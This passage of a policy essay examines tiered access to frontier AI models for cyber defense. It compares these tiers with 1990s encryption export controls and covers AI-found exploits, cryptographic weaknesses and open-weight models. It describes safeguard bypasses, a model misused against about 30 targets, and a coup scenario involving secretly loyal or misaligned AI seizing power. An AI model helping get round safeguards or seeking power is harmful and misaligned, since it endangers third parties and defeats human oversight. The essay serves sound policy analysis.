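Suppose that defenders find 1,000 flaws on the day they get a new model and patch half of the remaining ones every two months. After two months 500 are left, after four months 250, and after six months 125. If attackers then get an equally good model, they face an eighth of the original flaws. In general, with a lead of *L* months and half of the remaining flaws patched every *H* months, the number left is 1,000 × 2^(−*L*/*H*). A shorter lead or slower patching quickly reduces the benefit:

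| Lead over attackers | Half patched every 2 months | Half patched every 4 months | Half patched every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 125 left | 354 left | 500 left |
| 4 months | 250 left | 500 left | 630 left |
| 2 months | 500 left | 707 left | 794 left |

Only the ratio of the lead to the patching time matters, so patching twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lead. Defenders also have more control over patching speed, because neither they nor Anthropic can decide when Zhipu releases its next model. For the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, the right-hand column is probably the most realistic, since fewer than half of the reports made by May had led to known patches by November. With a four-month lead, most of these flaws would still be unpatched when a comparable open-weight model arrived.

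Counting the remaining flaws also overstates how much a head start protects, because an attacker may need only one. If a company's systems contain 20 of the 1,000 flaws, and each has a one-in-eight chance of remaining after six months, the company has a 93% chance of still having at least one. But attackers may not find the same flaws as defenders, and the company's other defenses may stop an attacker who exploits one.

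### Fixes that tell attackers where to look

A flaw can also remain dangerous after somebody has patched it, which the example doesn't account for. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix days or weeks before users receive it, and anyone can study the fix to find the flaw.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how well an open-weight model could do this. They worked offline and gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took up to two days and about $1,000 of computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on setup and testing. Attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, and Firefox's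 October 27 release fixed it.

Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the danger varies between programs. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and both browsers now update every week. But if a volunteer project has no automatic updates, a head start that produces hundreds of public fixes may leave users who install them late worse off for a while, once attackers have a capable open model.

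### Defenders who don't get access

The main objection to differential access is that many defenders don't qualify for privileged access. They follow the rules and go without the restricted models, while attackers use any model they can get.

In the example above, suppose that 250 of the 1,000 flaws are in software whose owners have no access to the model, and that nobody finds or patches them. After six months the other owners have reduced their 750 flaws to 94, so 344 remain in total. Doubling the lead to a year still leaves 262. Admitting the excluded owners at the start would have left 125 after six months. A longer lead can't make up for excluding owners, at least if they make no progress by themselves. In reality, approved partners can share their findings with outsiders, as Glasswing's members eventually could.

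The objection gets stronger over time. In the first months, most attackers don't have the new capability either, so an excluded hospital is hardly worse off than before, except against states with their own models or criminals with borrowed access. Once an open-weight model catches up, the hospital faces attackers who have the capability, while its supplier may still refuse it the same kind of help. It could run the open model itself, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders. But the hospital may lack the staff, and its rules may not allow a Chinese model.

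Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. A hospital has to make sure that an AI agent doesn't break the systems its patients depend on, whereas a criminal has much less reason to care.

A provider could therefore relax each restriction on security work once open-weight models can do the work it restricts. Anthropic began letting Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code in September, a few weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, though the timing may be a coincidence. Providers still have some reason to wait longer, because a safeguarded public model is easier for attackers to use than one they have to host themselves.

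This reasoning applies much less well to biology. AISI's estimate covers only security tasks, and AISI warns against extending it to other abilities. A short head start would also give less protection, because vaccines take much longer to produce than software fixes.

### Where models differ from ciphers

A leak has different consequences under access tiers for AI models than under export controls on cryptography, because a weak cipher exposes its own user and a restricted model only withholds help. When someone abroad installed PGP, the NSA lost the ability to read that person's email, and usually nobody else was harmed. Someone who gets past a model's safeguards may gain the means to attack many other people, as the group that used Claude against about 30 targets did. Access tiers therefore have to work better than the export controls did, because even a few leaks can seriously harm third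 parties.

The strength of a cipher is also easier to state than the strength of a model's safeguards. Blaze and colleagues calculated the cost of breaking a 40-bit key, but nobody can do the same for the next jailbreak.

A provider can change a hosted model for everyone at once. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours in June, whereas export ciphers were still on web servers fifteen years after the government stopped requiring them. Open-weight models are more like the old software, because their developers can't recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. But a leftover cipher becomes more dangerous as computers get faster, while a leftover hacking tool gradually becomes less useful if defenders repair the flaws it can find.

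### One system for both tiers

The comparison is closest when one system serves both tiers, as the exported Netscape browser did and the model behind Fable and Mythos does.

A December test of OpenAI's models indicates how much ability such a gate can hold back. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's most secure simulated network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a route into this network, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI's models ran without their security safeguards in the test, so members of the public should not get the same result. But someone who got past all the safeguards would have the models' full ability.

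Providers can combine several safeguards. OpenAI, for example, uses external filters and trains its models to refuse, which makes a bypass harder but leaves the models able to help with hacking. To limit what a failed safeguard exposes, a provider has to give the public a model that never had that ability or withhold the stronger model entirely, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Either way, ordinary users lose much more than help with hacking.

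## Who gains power from access tiers

Even when a tier reduces misuse, it gives power to whoever decides who belongs in it. For cryptography in the 1990s, the US government almost always made that decision, and the software companies that had to follow its rules mostly wanted looser ones. AI companies set most of their tiers themselves, so a restriction can strengthen the company that imposes it.

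| Tier | Who decided | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| 40-bit export ciphers | US government | Intelligence agencies, and foreign firms selling stronger encryption |
| Strong encryption for banks | US government, with certificate sellers checking applicants | Approved banks and their customers |
| TEA1 radios | European standards experts, under export rules | Anyone who knew about the short key |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with some influence from officials | Selected partners |
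| Fable's limits on AI research | Anthropic | Anthropic, relative to other AI developers |
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Approved organizations |
| Directive of June 12 | US government | Developers of foreign and open-weight models |

### Labs as gatekeepers

For decades, security companies competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios observed in June that they now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from April, while a competitor that Anthropic had not selected could not buy it. It is too early to tell whether the partners have won customers through this access.

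Microsoft and Netscape announced on the same day in 1997 that they had permission to export strong encryption for banks, so neither got much of a head start. A private gatekeeper has less reason than a government to be even-handed. Anthropic judges applications for access to its models itself, and it competes with some of the applicants because its Claude Security product scans code for vulnerabilities. Nobody has shown that it rejected a firm for being a competitor, and it admitted two of the largest security firms at launch.

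Most researchers can't avoid the gatekeepers by building their own frontier model. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says that training one costs billions of dollars and that universities have almost no access to enough computing power. He thinks the incentives of a few organizations are concentrating power, though nobody planned it, and that those organizations' good intentions "are not a governance system". When Anthropic limited Fable's help with AI research, a university laboratory therefore had fewer alternatives than a large competitor did.

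### When officials help choose

Officials help decide who gets the least restricted models. In late June, the government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to a news story copied in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Officials could come to reward loyalty with access. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI writes that trusted-partner status can be commercially valuable, and that an AI company that gives the government early access may find it easier to win public contracts. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse because the government had designated it a supply-chain risk during their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials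 could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies they consider disobedient.

A delay alone can be a severe penalty. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies have only a few months after a release to earn good margins before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, Anthropic lost about a tenth of it when Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

The evidence for political favoritism is mixed. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, although the two were not in a comparable public dispute. This suggests officials were worried about what the models could do. But the government's order to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties, whereas OpenAI received a request. The threshold for review is classified and the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't easily tell a security judgment from a political one.

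In 1996, the US government rewarded cooperation by letting companies export 56-bit encryption if they committed to key recovery. Many people disliked the terms, but the government published them in the Federal Register, where every company could read them.

### Allies and developing countries

The June directive showed America's allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. Hurel expected this to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own AI. The European Commission had just announced a package that included support for European open-source tools and a proposed law to expand computing infrastructure. In Britain, a coalition including the defense companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK planned a national frontier model. Hurel doubts that such projects will bring full independence.

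Eight days before the directive, Tanabe had advised governments to secure access to frontier models through diplomacy and to consider developing their own. She described three possible futures. Controlled access could expand and work well, it could split into an unstable two-tier system, or comparable models could become widely available despite the controls. She thought the world was then in the first and warned that the third would leave little time to prepare for misuse.

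By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated networks, so anyone with enough hardware could have roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic had restricted in June. But access to the newest models was still controlled.

Foreign developers used the directive in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe three releases that followed it:

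- The Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that customers could run anywhere.
- Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later, built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

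Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the American policy. The policy could have prompted the advertising, but hardly the models, because training a competitive model takes far longer than a day. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and low prices probably explain a good part of it.

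Developing countries also had their own projects before the directive. Latin America has Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February, and Southeast Asia has SEA-LION. Singapore's national program and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, says the actions of Anthropic and the US government in June sped up efforts by businesses and states to get AI "that no one else can terminate".

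A downloaded model meets that condition, but its users still depend on someone else for the next version. China's draft export controls would simplify licensing for open-source releases, but officials in Beijing would still have a role in approving some of them. In the 1990s, two Australians could write a strong encryption library from public documentation, but few countries can train a frontier model. Reducing dependence on Washington may therefore increase dependence on Beijing.

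### Models that only the developer uses

The highest tier consists of models that a developer has not released, and nobody can apply for it. Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Anthropic had finished training the model behind Fable 5 more than two months before the public could use it. He based this on the April launch of Mythos Preview, so the figure is rough.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 show how much a developer can learn from such models. Their researchers had found the weaknesses in recent months, in cryptography that already protects the internet. The flaws have always existed in the mathematics, so the remedy is to switch algorithms. Both companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is also designed to withstand quantum computers. They brought the switch forward by several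 years, to the first half of 2027.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On December 2, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, some of which are common on websites.

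Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks.

There is a good case for this secrecy. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and a published method would help attackers immediately. Anthropic has published results when the danger was lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a new signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

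The secrecy also causes problems. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. Outsiders can't check the December findings this way. Businesses can't tell which systems to replace first, and official warnings without details caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption but still advised a quick move to the new algorithms.

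The NSA both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications. It could use a weakness to read foreign traffic until other countries switch, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. It had a similar advantage when it held part of every International Lotus Notes key, but the makers of Notes described that arrangement publicly.

### Slower disclosure or slower research

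The New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, confining any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The request reportedly came weeks before the public warnings. VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) compared the situation to "a secret regulatory regime". On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

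Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing research, though she accepts that researchers should sometimes delay publication to give others time to protect their systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for decades to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

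Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the December findings support her argument. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so others may well do the same. A pause would have restricted only the companies that were reporting their discoveries to the US government. It might have delayed the spread of attack methods if hostile states were far behind, but defenders would have known less.

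Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement. But her article also defends open inquiry and independent peer review, and the companies gave no date for publishing the methods that reviewers would need.

### Could exclusive access help a small group seize power?

Much more capable models could give their owners a far larger advantage. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) of Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. One version of their argument starts from exclusive access:

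1. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check.
2. A few leaders of an AI company or government get exclusive access to the strongest systems.
3. They use the systems for hacking, weapons development, strategy and persuasion, and gain an increasing advantage over everyone else.
4. They take control before others can catch up or respond.

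They also worry that leaders could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them and later place those systems in the military.

The claim that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a plotter now needs is about future systems. Today's models can do a lot of programming and office work, but a plotter would still need people to occupy buildings and enforce orders. Automated weapons and administration would gradually reduce that need, which is a reason to watch who controls them.

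Exclusive access already exists to a limited degree. For a while, only the companies and the officials they told knew about the cryptographic weaknesses. But each company had a competitor making similar discoveries, and both reported what they found. A group planning to seize power would keep its discoveries secret, so the episode shows that private access can produce dangerous knowledge but is little evidence of how a less responsible owner would use it.

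The length of the developer's lead matters most for the last two steps. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and its unreleased model makes its researchers twice as fast as everyone else's. After six months, its lead has grown to nine months. If the model makes its researchers only 10% faster, the lead grows to 3.6 months. In June, Anthropic said AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Releasing the model would speed up competitors too, so the developer's lead grows fastest if it keeps the model to itself.

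Giving the government exclusive access would not resolve the concerns of Davidson and his colleagues, who worry as much about heads of state as about company executives. The month of government testing in the June executive order is very far from a coup, but the classified threshold makes it harder for outsiders to notice if that access expands.

A commenter in the paper's online discussion pointed out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with it and would have few other people to keep the AI under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it makes a reckless attempt more dangerous.

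The argument gives a strong reason not to let one group use the most capable systems alone and unobserved, even if that group has behaved well so far. It doesn't show that anyone could use a 2026 model to seize a country.

### The case for open models, and against them

If everyone could download the strongest models, nobody could control who used them or take back a dangerous ability. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They expected AI to make sophisticated hacking skills cheaper and easier to get, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories profit from closed models, but the increase in attacks this autumn, some of them with cheap open models, fits the warning.

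Shortly after Mythos Preview launched, Lambert defended open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that the world can't rely indefinitely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure, and that strong open models help outsiders assess the danger. He also argued that if the United States banned them, another country would become the center of development. He thought cost would limit misuse. By his rough estimate, running a model the size of Mythos might take about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day, so many more people could download one than use it.

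Lambert conceded that hacking might be the ability that makes publishing a model's parameters "morally grey". After Fable 5 launched, he also argued that governments will not let a private company keep sole control of such a powerful technology, so AI will eventually be either state-controlled or open. He considers openness much safer.

Lambert's point about cost has become weaker. An attempt at the British institute's long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so an attacker doesn't need to rent 100 chips. But an attacker who uses a hosting company gives that company a chance to notice. Lambert had also welcomed the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduced a closed model's abilities, because it left time to monitor the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, matched Mythos 5 on the simulated networks after about five months.

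Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi accepts that open models can reduce the concentration of power, but notes that Nvidia benefits if many companies train models and none is large enough to develop its own chips. Lambert (2026) describes Nvidia's interest in the same way in *Interconnects*.

Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers share their strongest systems with several independent organizations, so that no group has sole access. This would provide a check on the developer without giving the systems to every criminal. It would work only if the organizations were independent of the developer and of one another, and each additional organization would be another place from which access could leak.

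### Published criteria, appeals and independent selection

Hurel wants governments and AI companies to publish what triggers a review and what an organization must do to count as trusted. Because formal standards take a long time, she suggests agreeing on minimum disclosures first. In June, a group of technology and security executives similarly asked the Commerce Secretary for open and scientific risk assessments.

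The history of encryption supports publishing the criteria for access, even where the restriction stays. German banks knew about the 40-bit limit, so they could look for a stronger product, while TEA1's users had no warning that their encryption was limited. Anthropic's published requirements for its cyber program show that an AI company can explain its rules without revealing how to get past its safeguards.

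Hurel also asks what recourse an excluded user has. Anthropic wants the law to set out a process for when the government blocks a model, but it promises applicants rejected from its own program only that they can reapply. Bernstein's case over encryption code put pressure on the government, but it lasted from 1995 to 2003, and a new model may be outdated within months. For an appeal over access to be of much use, someone other than the original reviewer would have to decide it within days or weeks.

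Shevlane suggested in 2022 that independent bodies could set the rules for access to AI. The bank exception of 1997 shows why they would need power over the criteria as well as the job of checking applicants. VeriSign could apply the government's criteria fairly and still have to turn away a doctor with sensitive records. Independent bodies would also need funding that doesn't depend on the AI companies.

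### Internal use and expiry dates

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to be more open about what their systems can do and how they use their computing power. The unpublished White House framework reportedly includes a limited version of this, in which companies would log who uses a covered model during the government's review.

If developers reported only to the government, much of the problem would remain. Officials learned a great deal about commercial encryption through export licensing in the 1990s, while the public learned little about what the NSA could read. A developer could also report to outside auditors and a legislature, and publish a summary of how much computing power it gives its unreleased models and for what purposes. It could do all of this without describing a cryptographic attack.

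Hurel also recommends making privileged access temporary and revocable. She asks whether 30 days is the shortest period the government needs for a review or just the one negotiators could agree on. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but opposes restricting access as a long-term policy.

The 40-bit limit had no expiry date, although everyone involved knew that computers were getting faster. When the government allowed 56-bit exports in 1996, it limited the permission to two years but still set no end date for the restriction. An AI company could instead let a restriction on security work lapse after six months, unless it can show that open-weight models still can't do that work.

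Setting a fixed date to end secrecy would be riskier for cryptographic weaknesses. Many organizations will probably still be using the old algorithms long after Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced theirs, just as websites still accepted export ciphers fifteen years after they no longer had to. The companies could let independent cryptographers examine the methods in confidence now, and publish them once the most important systems have switched.
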